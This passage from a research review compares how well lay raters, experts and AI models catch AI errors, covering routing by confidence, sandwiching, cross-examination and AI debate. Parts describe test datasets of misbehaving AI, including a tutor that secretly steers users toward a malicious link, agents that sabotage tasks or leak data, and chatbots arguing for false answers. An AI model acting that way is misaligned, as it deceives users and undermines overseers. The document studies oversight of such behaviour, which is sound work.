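The evidence may not account for the whole rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. Many of the people in the new run had taken part before, and the researchers suggest that practice may have helped. A third wave supports this. It drew on the same pool later, when raters had more experience of this task and of similar ones for other Google teams. Working unassisted, individual raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and on 74.1% of the 280 hard ones, up from 67.3% in the second.

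| Raters | What they saw | Accuracy on the full set after routing |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | Nothing from the AI | 89.3% |
| Rerun open to the whole pool | Evidence | 91.3% |
| Third wave | Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Third wave | Evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Third wave | Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Among practiced raters, the evidence added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The fullest display now did clear harm. It lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. (The third wave had fewer ratings per sentence than the earlier ones, about 3.6, so its rows are best compared with each other.)

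A likely explanation is that practiced raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotes added little new information, while its verdicts could still mislead them. If so, a developer who tests an assistant on new raters will overestimate how much it helps the same people a few months later.

Learning may not explain all of the improvement. The study compares waves of raters rather than following individuals, so weaker raters may have dropped out while better ones stayed. For a developer the result is much the same either way, since an experienced pool is more accurate than a new one.

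Paying for accuracy had less effect. In the bonus experiment, run alongside and shortly after the second wave, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unassisted raters improved from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could be chance. Where the AI was wrong, they improved from 61.4% to 67.1%, so extra effort may have helped a little on the hardest sentences. But if carelessness had caused most of the mistakes, the chance to double their pay should have improved accuracy more.

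### Looking up what one does not know

Lay raters could correct the AI here because they didn't need to know the answers in advance. Few people know offhand whether phosphorus feeds algae, but almost anyone can look it up in a couple of minutes. The raters needed to be able to find, read and judge a source, which many people can do without special training.

The AI could search the web too, so access to information doesn't explain why people did better on the slice. What mattered was that the two made different mistakes. Unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time where the AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong, so the AI's failures were only somewhat harder for them than its successes. If people and the AI had been fooled by the same things, the second number would have been far lower. (It is less impressive than it looks, since guessing between two options gives 50%.)

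Jain and colleagues had no group that was barred from searching, so they can't show how much of the raters' accuracy came from looking things up. The experiment by Si and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, and people who also saw the Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time. Neither group had special knowledge, so the 14-point difference came from having relevant passages to read.

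Reading material helps only if it contains the answer. The passages in that experiment held all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people did worse on the rest. The same is true of language models. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that their accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when evidence chosen by human annotators replaced the documents that a search had retrieved. In one test, a leading model did worse with the retrieved documents than with the claim alone.

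Searching online to check misinformation can also make people more likely to believe it, according to five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). Most of the sentences Jain and colleagues used were probably easier to check, since they came from ordinary chatbot replies and not from anyone trying to deceive. A search engine may help raters less when they check propaganda or fresh rumors.

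Some questions can't be looked up by someone who doesn't understand them. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the multiple-choice questions in GPQA, a well-known benchmark, so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Experts in the field got 65%. The outsiders could search the same web as Google's raters and had far more time, but they lacked the training to know what to search for or how to use what they found.

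A developer trying to repeat Google's result should therefore ask whether a lay rater could settle the AI's uncertain cases with a few minutes of searching. Lay raters often could for sentences from everyday chatbot replies, though each extra right answer took about two hours of paid rating. But when Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on nine datasets, including graduate-level science and deception detection, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, lay raters often couldn't settle the cases the AI was least sure about, and did worse on them than the AI.

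## A nine-dataset study, where lay raters did worse than the AI on its uncertain cases

Xu and colleagues (a different Xu from the one behind RLTHF) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources and had lay raters and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer them. On the test questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and combining its answers with the raters' raised this to 69.3%.

### The questions and the raters

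The researchers recruited 424 people on Prolific and kept the 420 who passed attention checks. All came from a pool of people experienced in evaluating AI output, but none were chosen for expertise in the subjects. They earned £15 an hour and spent about three minutes per question on average. Even "unassisted" raters could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Each question got at least three answers, and the researchers used the majority answer as the human answer.

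GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated a confidence each time. Its most common answer became the AI's answer, and the average confidence of the runs that gave that answer became the AI's confidence. The researchers calibrated these confidences with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw confidence with the accuracy observed at similar levels on other questions and never gives a lower raw confidence a higher calibrated value than a higher one. They used 40% of the questions for fitting and 60% for testing. They excluded SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right. That left 952 test questions.

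| Source | Task | Lay raters | AI | Only the raters right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Facts that take web searches to find | 69.4% | 86.7% | 6.1% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% | 8.9% |
| BIG-Bench | Puzzles, logic and humor | 29.7% | 61.6% | 6.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% | 10.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | 5.7% |
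| Hidden Agenda | Spotting a chatbot tutor that manipulates its user | 83.3% | 81.7% | 11.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spotting an AI agent that sabotages its task | 42.2% | 57.8% | 21.9% |
| Web of Lies | Spotting a chatbot that argues for false answers | 73.3% | 81.7% | 11.7% |
| All 952 | | 49.9% | 68.9% | 8.9% |

The raters beat the AI only on Hidden Agenda, and there by a single question out of 60.

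Two of these rows are hard to interpret. On GPQA Diamond, the raters' screen always listed the correct answer first. Xu and colleagues checked whether this had biased them and found that they picked the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice questions. But since the first option was always correct, 38.2% is also the raters' accuracy, so it can't show whether they knew the answers or had noticed the pattern.

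SHADE-Arena's gold labels can be wrong. A transcript counted as deceptive if the agent finished both its normal job and a secret harmful one, and as innocent if it finished only the normal job. An agent that attempted sabotage and failed would count as innocent. Shi and colleagues, who reused the dataset, read one transcript where raters seemed to have wrongly trusted a model's verdict of "suspicious", and found that the agent had in fact leaked data. The labels were also unbalanced. Because 71 of the 106 transcripts were labeled deceptive, calling every transcript suspicious would have scored about 67%, well above both the raters and the AI.

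### Four more right answers out of 952

Xu and colleagues tried several routing rules on the full test set. The simplest used only a threshold on the AI's confidence. Another also required the raters' confidence to be above a threshold, and a third required it to be at least as high as the AI's. The researchers fitted the thresholds separately for each dataset, except for the three deception sets, which they pooled.

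The best rules produced 660 correct answers, compared with 656 for the AI alone. Three of the four extra correct answers came from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. The gain was mostly on searchable facts, as in Google's study, where the same approach had added 1.6 points.

One of these rules gave people nine questions that they answered correctly and the AI got wrong. Its net gain was four, so it must also have replaced five correct AI answers with wrong ones. If the rule were no better than the AI alone, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur about 42% of the time. The researchers estimated a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so they can't distinguish a small gain from none. The study is more informative about large gains. So few answers changed in either direction that a true gain as big as Google's would be surprising for this rule and these questions.

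### The cost of sending the whole slice to lay raters

To study hard cases more closely, Xu and colleagues took the questions on which the AI was least confident, using the bottom 20% for BIG-Bench and the bottom 10% for each of the other datasets. This subset had 122 test questions. The AI answered 37.7% of them correctly, compared with 28.4% for a single unassisted rater and 35.2% for the majority vote of three.

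Suppose a developer had sent all 122 to people, which is 12.8% of the test set. With one rater per question, the routing formula gives

0.128 × (0.284 − 0.377) = −0.012

so accuracy would have fallen by 1.2 points, from 68.9% to 67.7%. With majority votes the loss would have been 0.3 points. The vote would have corrected 19 of the AI's errors and overwritten 22 of its right answers. At the study's average pace and pay, those votes would take about 18 hours of work and cost about £270, for three fewer right answers.

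The raters' results varied a lot by dataset, although the numbers are small. On FACTS Search, they got 9 of the 20 slice questions right and the AI got 6. On QuALITY, where each question requires reading a long text, they got 6 of 16 and the AI got 10. On Humanity's Last Exam, neither got any of the 11 right. A developer who sent raters only the FACTS Search questions would have gained three correct answers.

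The raters did come closer to the AI's level on questions where it had low confidence. Their majority vote was 19 points behind the AI over the whole test set, but only 2.5 points behind on the low-confidence slice. In Google's study the raters started only 7 points behind, so a similar narrowing put them ahead.

Sending raters only some of the questions in the slice worked better than sending all of them. With majority votes, the best rule for choosing questions got 51 of the 122 right, compared with the AI's 46, though this difference was not statistically significant. In an analysis of individual answers, combining unassisted raters' answers with the AI's did produce a significant gain, with the odds of a right answer 2.6 times those of the AI alone (p < 0.001). But the routing rules raised raw accuracy only from 37.7% to at most 39.3%. The statistical model compares results on the same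 question, and routing changed nothing on most questions, so a few changed answers probably account for the large ratio.

### How often both were wrong

Xu and colleagues also counted how often the raters and the AI were right or wrong on the same questions, for all 952 in the test set:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 390 | 85 |
| Raters wrong | 266 | 211 |

The raters were right on 59% of the questions the AI got right (390 of 656) but on only 29% of those it got wrong (85 of 296). If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right about half the time on both sets of questions and corrected about 148 AI errors instead of 85.

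Some of this shortfall comes from mixing easy and hard datasets. Both the raters and the AI did badly on Humanity's Last Exam and well on Hidden Agenda, which makes their errors look related even if they were unrelated within each dataset. Repeating the calculation separately for each dataset, using the accuracies in the first table, gives about 114 AI errors that the raters would have corrected if their errors were unrelated to the AI's. So roughly half of the shortfall comes from differences between datasets, and the rest from individual questions that both tended to get wrong. SHADE-Arena was the only dataset where the raters corrected more errors than this calculation predicts (14 against about 11), and its labels are doubtful.

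Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest case of shared difficulty. The AI got 71 of its 88 test questions wrong. The raters answered only five of those 71 (7%) correctly and got the other 66 wrong too. The benchmark's official answers were often wrong, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may have been correct.

The raters' access to AI tools may have added to the overlap. Any who asked a chatbot would tend to repeat its errors, but the study did not measure how many did this. A developer who wants an independent check on a model may need to control which tools the raters use.

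The overlap is not peculiar to GPT-5-mini, the only model Xu and colleagues tested. Shi and colleagues tested newer models and found almost the same ratio. In both studies, people corrected about 58% as many errors as they would have if their own errors were unrelated to the models'. The overlap might still be different for other models. GPT-5-mini was already well behind the best models by October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra highest.

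Most of the questions were also public, so GPT-5-mini may have seen some of them in training. That would raise its accuracy above what a developer could expect on new questions and make the raters look worse by comparison.

### Why confidence picked the wrong questions

Of the 85 questions that only the raters got right, the routing rule gave people nine. The AI's average confidence in each group of questions explains why:

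| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only the raters | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

The AI was least confident on the questions that both it and the people got wrong. A low confidence threshold therefore sends people mostly questions they can't answer either, which costs money without correcting anything. A higher threshold sends them more of the 85 questions where they would correct the AI, but also more of the 266 where they would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Xu and colleagues tried every possible threshold on the test questions themselves, and the best one gained only six right answers.

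Yet the AI's confidence score had some success at finding the model's errors, though not at finding the ones a person could correct. Across the 191 low-confidence questions, including those set aside for fitting, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 80% of the time. Part of this came from differences between the datasets, because a confidence score can do well just by being lower on Humanity's Last Exam than on Hidden Agenda.

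The researchers compared 39 ways of calculating confidence from GPT-5-mini's answers. On the three deception sets, none separated right answers from wrong ones appreciably better than chance. These sets made up 19% of the test questions but included 28 of the 85 that only the raters got right, and routing brought no improvement on any of them. SHADE-Arena's labels may be part of the reason, since no confidence score can predict which answers will be marked wrong because of a faulty label.

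Shi and colleagues later found a somewhat better signal for the same questions with a different model, Qwen3.5-9B. They trained an add-on to read the model's reasoning and predict whether its answer was right. On SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies, the add-on ranked a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 62% for checking whether five repeated answers agreed. They were less successful at predicting whether a person would be right, reaching 61% across the datasets they could score.

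There is also a mathematical limit to how much calibration can help. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that when two sources give calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions, any fixed rule for combining them will sometimes do worse than the less accurate source, unless the rule essentially always follows the same source.

An invented example with 100 questions shows how this can happen. The AI is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70 right. A person is 80% confident on the first 50 questions, getting 40 right, and 60% confident on the other 50, getting 30 right. Both are perfectly calibrated and both score 70%. Suppose the AI is right on all of the first 50 questions and on only 20 of the rest. If a developer follows whoever is more confident on each question, they use the person's answers for the first half and the AI's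 for the second. That gets 40 + 20 = 60 right, ten fewer than either the person or the AI alone. The developer couldn't tell from the confidences where the AI was strong, and could learn that only from data on both sources' answers to the same questions.

### Showing raters two possible answers

Xu and colleagues also tested two forms of assistance on the low-confidence cases, with separate groups of 46 and 59 raters. In top-2 assistance, GPT-5-mini proposed its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and the rater could choose one or give another. In subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split the question into smaller ones and gave the rater the ones it was unsure of.

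| Accuracy on the 122 questions | Single rater | Majority vote | Single rater, AI right | Single rater, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 28.4% | 35.2% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top-2 assistance | 38.3% | 38.5% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 26.3% | 29.5% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Top-2 assistance raised a single rater's accuracy by ten points, to just above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was largest where the AI was already right. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could easily be due to chance.

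Majority voting raised unassisted raters' accuracy by nearly seven points but added almost nothing for assisted raters. All the assisted raters saw the same two suggestions, so they probably made more of the same mistakes. On FACTS Search, a single rater's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 36.7% with assistance, while the majority's fell from 45% to 30%. Sending the whole slice to assisted raters and taking majority votes would have produced one more right answer than the AI got alone.

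The researchers interpret these results as over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, raters still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. But their accuracy on those questions was no lower than unassisted raters', so the evidence of harm is weaker here than in the studies by Jain and Shi and their colleagues. The evidence is clearer for 15 of the 191 questions in the full slice, where neither suggestion was right and the assisted majority gave a wrong answer while the unassisted majority gave the right one. Eight of these were from FACTS Search, where people could have found the answer themselves.

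The suggestions helped most with long texts. On 24 questions, assisted raters adopted a correct suggested answer that the unassisted majority had missed, and ten of these questions came from QuALITY. With a suggested answer, readers knew what to look for, so checking it was easier than finding the answer themselves. Suggestions did more harm on tedious tasks, such as working out a long nested logical expression, where accepting an answer is much less work than checking it.

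Raters also seemed to favor whichever suggestion came first. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three candidates in random order and hiding how the model ranked them, but this didn't solve the problem. On a test about deceptive AI messages, when the model's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. The top-ranked candidate may have had the most convincing explanation.

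### Dividing questions into parts

For subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts on average, answered each part, and scored its confidence in each answer. Raters had to answer the parts scored below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could correct the others. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one.

By Xu and colleagues' own figures, delegation lowered majority-vote accuracy on the slice from 35.2% to 29.5%, although they say that both forms of assistance improved accuracy. Results varied widely between subjects. On FACTS Search, raters using delegation got 11 of 20 questions right, compared with 9 for unassisted raters and 6 for the AI. Many of these questions require finding several facts and connecting them, and a rater can look up each missing fact separately. Raters using delegation also got two of the 11 questions from Humanity's Last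 Exam right, while the AI and unassisted raters got none.

On QuALITY it raised the score from 6 of 16 to 10, but this is little evidence about human correction, because GPT-5-mini referred only 0.5% of the parts to raters and already scored 10 on its own.

On GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 6 of 12 to 1 of 12. Many of these questions require combining several pieces of expert knowledge. GPT-5-mini sometimes gave confident but wrong answers to every part, so the rater received no questions.

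Delegation got all 17 transcripts in the deception slice wrong, while random guessing would have got about half right. GPT-5-mini had divided the topic of each conversation into subtasks and left out the question about the assistant's behavior. In one transcript, a tutor secretly tried to get its user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The raters received ten subtasks on things like weeds and ground cover, but none on whether the tutor was acting suspiciously.

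Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the model had to state the overall goal and explain how each part served it. Their raters' accuracy did not fall sharply on deception in this way, and on SHADE-Arena they scored 71.7%, compared with 61.0% for unassisted raters. But across all datasets, the assisted raters' majority votes were right on 21.8% of the questions that Google's Gemini had got wrong, compared with 36.2% for unassisted raters. The model often filled in most of the parts itself, so raters mainly reviewed its answers.

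### Better routing or better-informed raters

Xu and colleagues conclude that the main bottlenecks are routing and assistance that fails to help people catch AI mistakes, and that the raters' accuracy matters less. They note that a perfect selector would have scored 77.8%, and that routing by confidence captured less than 5% of the possible gain.

The study also found patterns that a better router might use. On FACTS Search, the questions that only the raters got right were simple ones that a single search could answer, while those that only the AI got right required linking several facts. On Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as a chatbot steering the conversation toward getting a researcher's email address. The AI was better at noticing technical threats, such as suspicious links.

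Shi and colleagues tested this idea by writing the patterns from one set of questions into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which then decided whether a person or the AI should answer each question in another set. Averaged over eight datasets, this was about one point less accurate than using the AI for every question, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions did not work reliably on new questions, improving accuracy on one deception test but reducing it on a test of cultural knowledge.

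A perfect selector is also a generous standard. It would have to identify the right answer every time the two sources differed, and a system that could do that would have little need for the raters. Even with perfect selection, 211 of the 952 questions would still have wrong answers, because neither source gave the right one.

Raters who know more would reduce the need for precise routing. If specialists answered just half of the low-confidence questions correctly, sending them all 122 would raise overall accuracy by 0.128 × (0.50 − 0.377), or about 1.6 points, without a better router. With lay raters, the best possible confidence threshold gained 0.6 points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts could change the results, especially on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but they did not test any.

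## Non-experts checking answers on law, surgery and an unfamiliar language

The lay raters in the nine-dataset study often couldn't answer the questions that the AI got wrong. They might still have been able to judge its answers by questioning it or looking up its claims. An experiment at Anthropic in 2022 suggested that non-experts can do this well. In later experiments with questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers, people with a model's help were no more accurate than the model alone.

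### A model between laypeople and experts

Anthropic's researchers used sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Google DeepMind's fact-checking study also used. In this arrangement, the model is more capable than the lay participants but less capable than the experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts supply the gold labels at the end. The participants are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any expert, except that here the experts can check whether they succeeded.

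In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) simplified the design. Participants could only chat with the model, and published answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY, replaced live experts. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading them in full.

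| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no model | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method of prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person chatting with the model beat the model's best result by about ten percentage points on both tasks. Routing mostly failed to achieve this complementarity in the later studies.

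The results come from only eight people, four for each task. The researchers had hired ten but excluded one from each group who did far better than the rest without help (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). They had a reason to do so, since sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but this also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which let them learn when to trust the model. Nobody could learn this way on questions whose answers are unknown.

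Even so, participants often trusted the model too much. The group vote reached its highest confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Participants said it helped to cross-examine the model. They asked about specific facts before asking for an answer, or reset the conversation and rephrased the question to see whether the reply changed. If this is how they caught the model's mistakes, the method might work on questions they knew nothing about.

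Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found a less encouraging pattern. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they didn't consult the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

The researchers suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, a person knows 40 answers and would have to guess on the other 60, while the model is right on 60% of both groups. The person would get about 55 right alone and the model would get 60, but the person would get 76 using this strategy.

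| Right answers | 40 questions the person knows | 60 the person doesn't know | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Model alone | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Person answers the 40, model the 60 | 40 | 36 | 76 |

These totals are close to the real ones on MMLU, and the person never had to evaluate the model's answers. The person replaced 16 of the model's errors with answers they already knew. The other 24 errors were on questions the person couldn't answer, and all 24 remained uncorrected.

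The gain also shrinks as models improve. Suppose a better model gets 39 of the 40 and 54 of the 60. It scores 93 alone and 94 with the person's help, because the person still can't correct its six errors on the unfamiliar questions. In targeted feedback, a lay rater who uses the strategy therefore adds information only where they know something the model doesn't.

The transcripts can't prove that participants worked this way. People probably ask more about hard questions, so long conversations would tend to end in wrong answers even if the questioning helped. Participants also sent four or five messages on the questions they got right, more than they needed to get the model's answer. However, the strategy requires people to recognize what they know, which fits the MMLU result that unaided participants' confidence differed from their accuracy by only about six points on average.

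The strategy can't explain the gain on QuALITY, because nobody knew the stories in advance. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between conversation length and accuracy on that task. Participants instead checked the model by asking it for quotes or distinctive terms and searching the story for them. As in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, people could correct a model when they had a source to compare its answers with.

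### Cross-examining a model on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people from Prolific to test whether people who know almost nothing about a subject can check a model's answers by questioning it. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban grammar. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew it was usually but not always right. They could question it for as long as they liked but could not search the web.

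The non-experts did slightly worse than the model. It was right 75% of the time, while people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Half the participants first read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy was not significantly different from the model's, or clearly better than the other group's.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the study, shows where the loss came from. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model, barely better than guessing. Afterwards, they correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also missed about 100 of the 576 questions it had got right, which is a net loss of about 28 correct answers under the routing formula.

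Many of the 72 corrections depended little on the participants' judgment. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation, since its replies varied from one attempt to the next. In a few others, participants misreported their choice or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, they noticed contradictions in the model's replies or worked out the answer from them. Only one person reported already knowing the answer.

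Cross-examination caught 40 of the model's 192 errors, about a fifth, so it had some value. But it depends on the model being inconsistent. A model that has thoroughly learned a false fact, or one that deceives competently, will repeat the same false answer however one asks.

Where the model was wrong, people who had read both opposing arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not. This result is promising, but the comparison was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

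### Twenty minutes of research per question

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues made checking easier. They hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork, all of whom had already completed a small version of the task. Each worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. For each one, they first said how likely each answer seemed, then read a written answer by GPT-4 and updated their estimate. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

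One question offered two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed by one word. According to GPT-4, one of the words meant "cry" and the other "scream". A non-expert could look up both words. The questions on law and surgery were harder to settle this way, because people had to find the relevant rule or diagnosis and then apply it to the case.

Half the participants also received about six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what exactly each Lojban word means.

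| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People who saw its answer and searched the web | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's research questions | 73% |
| Ten people who searched the web without seeing its answer | 73% |

At $17.50 per question, the non-experts' 5,088 answers cost about $89,000 before bonuses. A developer who had accepted GPT-4's answers unchanged would have had slightly more accurate labels without paying them.

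The research questions didn't help either. A model that has misunderstood a problem has trouble identifying where it went wrong. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged only 39% of its research questions likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was only 55%.

Higher pay had little visible effect, as in Google's study. In the extended version, the last 39 participants could earn a further $15 for every right answer. Those without research questions scored 74%, the same as earlier participants. Those with research questions scored 75%, up from 72%, but the instructions had changed as well as the pay.

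The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer had widely varying scores, although the group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among the people who saw GPT-4's answer and got no research questions, with a standard deviation of four points, compared with twelve for the group of ten. They clustered around the model's own score, as one would expect if most of these people usually ended up agreeing with it.

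People and GPT-4 were about equally accurate when working alone. If their errors had been unrelated, at least one would have been right on about 93% of the questions (1 − 0.27 × 0.25). Showing people the model's answer first made their judgments less independent, which may have lost much of that potential accuracy.

These results fit the pattern in a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which Recchia and colleagues cite. When the AI alone was more accurate than people alone, adding people typically made the results worse than the AI's, but when people were more accurate, the combination did better than either.

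### Why research raised confidence in wrong answers

After reading GPT-4's answer, participants became more confident in it, which was reasonable because they knew GPT-4 was usually right. On average, 20 minutes of research then made them more confident still, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so the research did help them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

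The extended version gives figures for a similar effect in the preliminary experiment, where people could consult only the model. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up about 82% confident in the model's answer if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. Participants started their research with a probable answer in mind. Any source that supported part of GPT-4's reasoning seemed to support its conclusion, even when the mistake was in another part. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and were therefore more confident in it.

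Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on the searcher's knowledge. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right. An expert who would expose 90% of wrong answers, and never doubts a right one, searches and finds no problem. The chance that the answer is right rises to 97%:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.10) = 0.97

A non-expert who would expose only 20% of wrong answers should end up at 79%:

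0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80) = 0.79

A non-expert who reasons like the expert will be far too confident. Correct reasoning would also lower people's average confidence in wrong answers. In this example, the non-expert stays at 79% on four-fifths of the wrong answers and drops to zero on the fifth that they expose, for an average of 63%. Participants' average confidence went up instead, so they were probably reading too much into what they found. (GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, so a few on which the easily found sources were misleading could explain part of the rise.)

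A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. It can affect labelers who have no belief about the question itself. One participant who couldn't follow a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", because the AI was right more often than not. A label chosen this way adds no information to the model's own answer.

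The two biases call for different remedies. Confirmation bias might weaken if people did their research before seeing the model's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people and AI did better together when the person tried the problem first, and their own participants noticed something similar. But a person who can't follow the question at all can only rely on the model's reputation, even if they try the problem first.

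Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of help, with two-choice questions, and they caution against drawing broad conclusions from their results about the promise of scalable oversight. The bias might be weaker with experts, or with stronger methods such as multi-round debate.

### Having two copies of a model argue

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Supporters hope that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly, which would give the honest side an advantage even when the judge knows little. In Google's fact-checking study, showing raters arguments for both sides made little difference. Two newer experiments, in which the debaters answered each other over three rounds, had better results.

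In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. The debaters were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could cite relevant sources, and the judges could question them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic flight. The judges could not look anything up. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The debater defending the true statement described how a ban had kept Concorde off profitable routes, and its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

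Both experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

| Judges' accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved people's judgments in both cases, but the adviser did not. On the COVID-19 claims, the difference was largest for people with mainstream views. The adviser talked them out of a correct answer in 23% of sessions, compared with 9% for debate. For skeptics, debate's advantage over the adviser could have been due to chance.

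The evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched from right to wrong, a clear improvement. But they had started ten points below the adviser's group, and with groups this small, the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. Even after the debate, people were right only 58% of the time on two-choice questions. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time without any debate, so an AI rater would have provided much more accurate labels.

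Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90% but lowered the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. On that view, debate is partly a way to give the judge evidence, and its advantage is that each side has a reason to bring up what the other leaves out.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, hearing from the adviser also raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without improving their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the adviser. Someone who answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.25.

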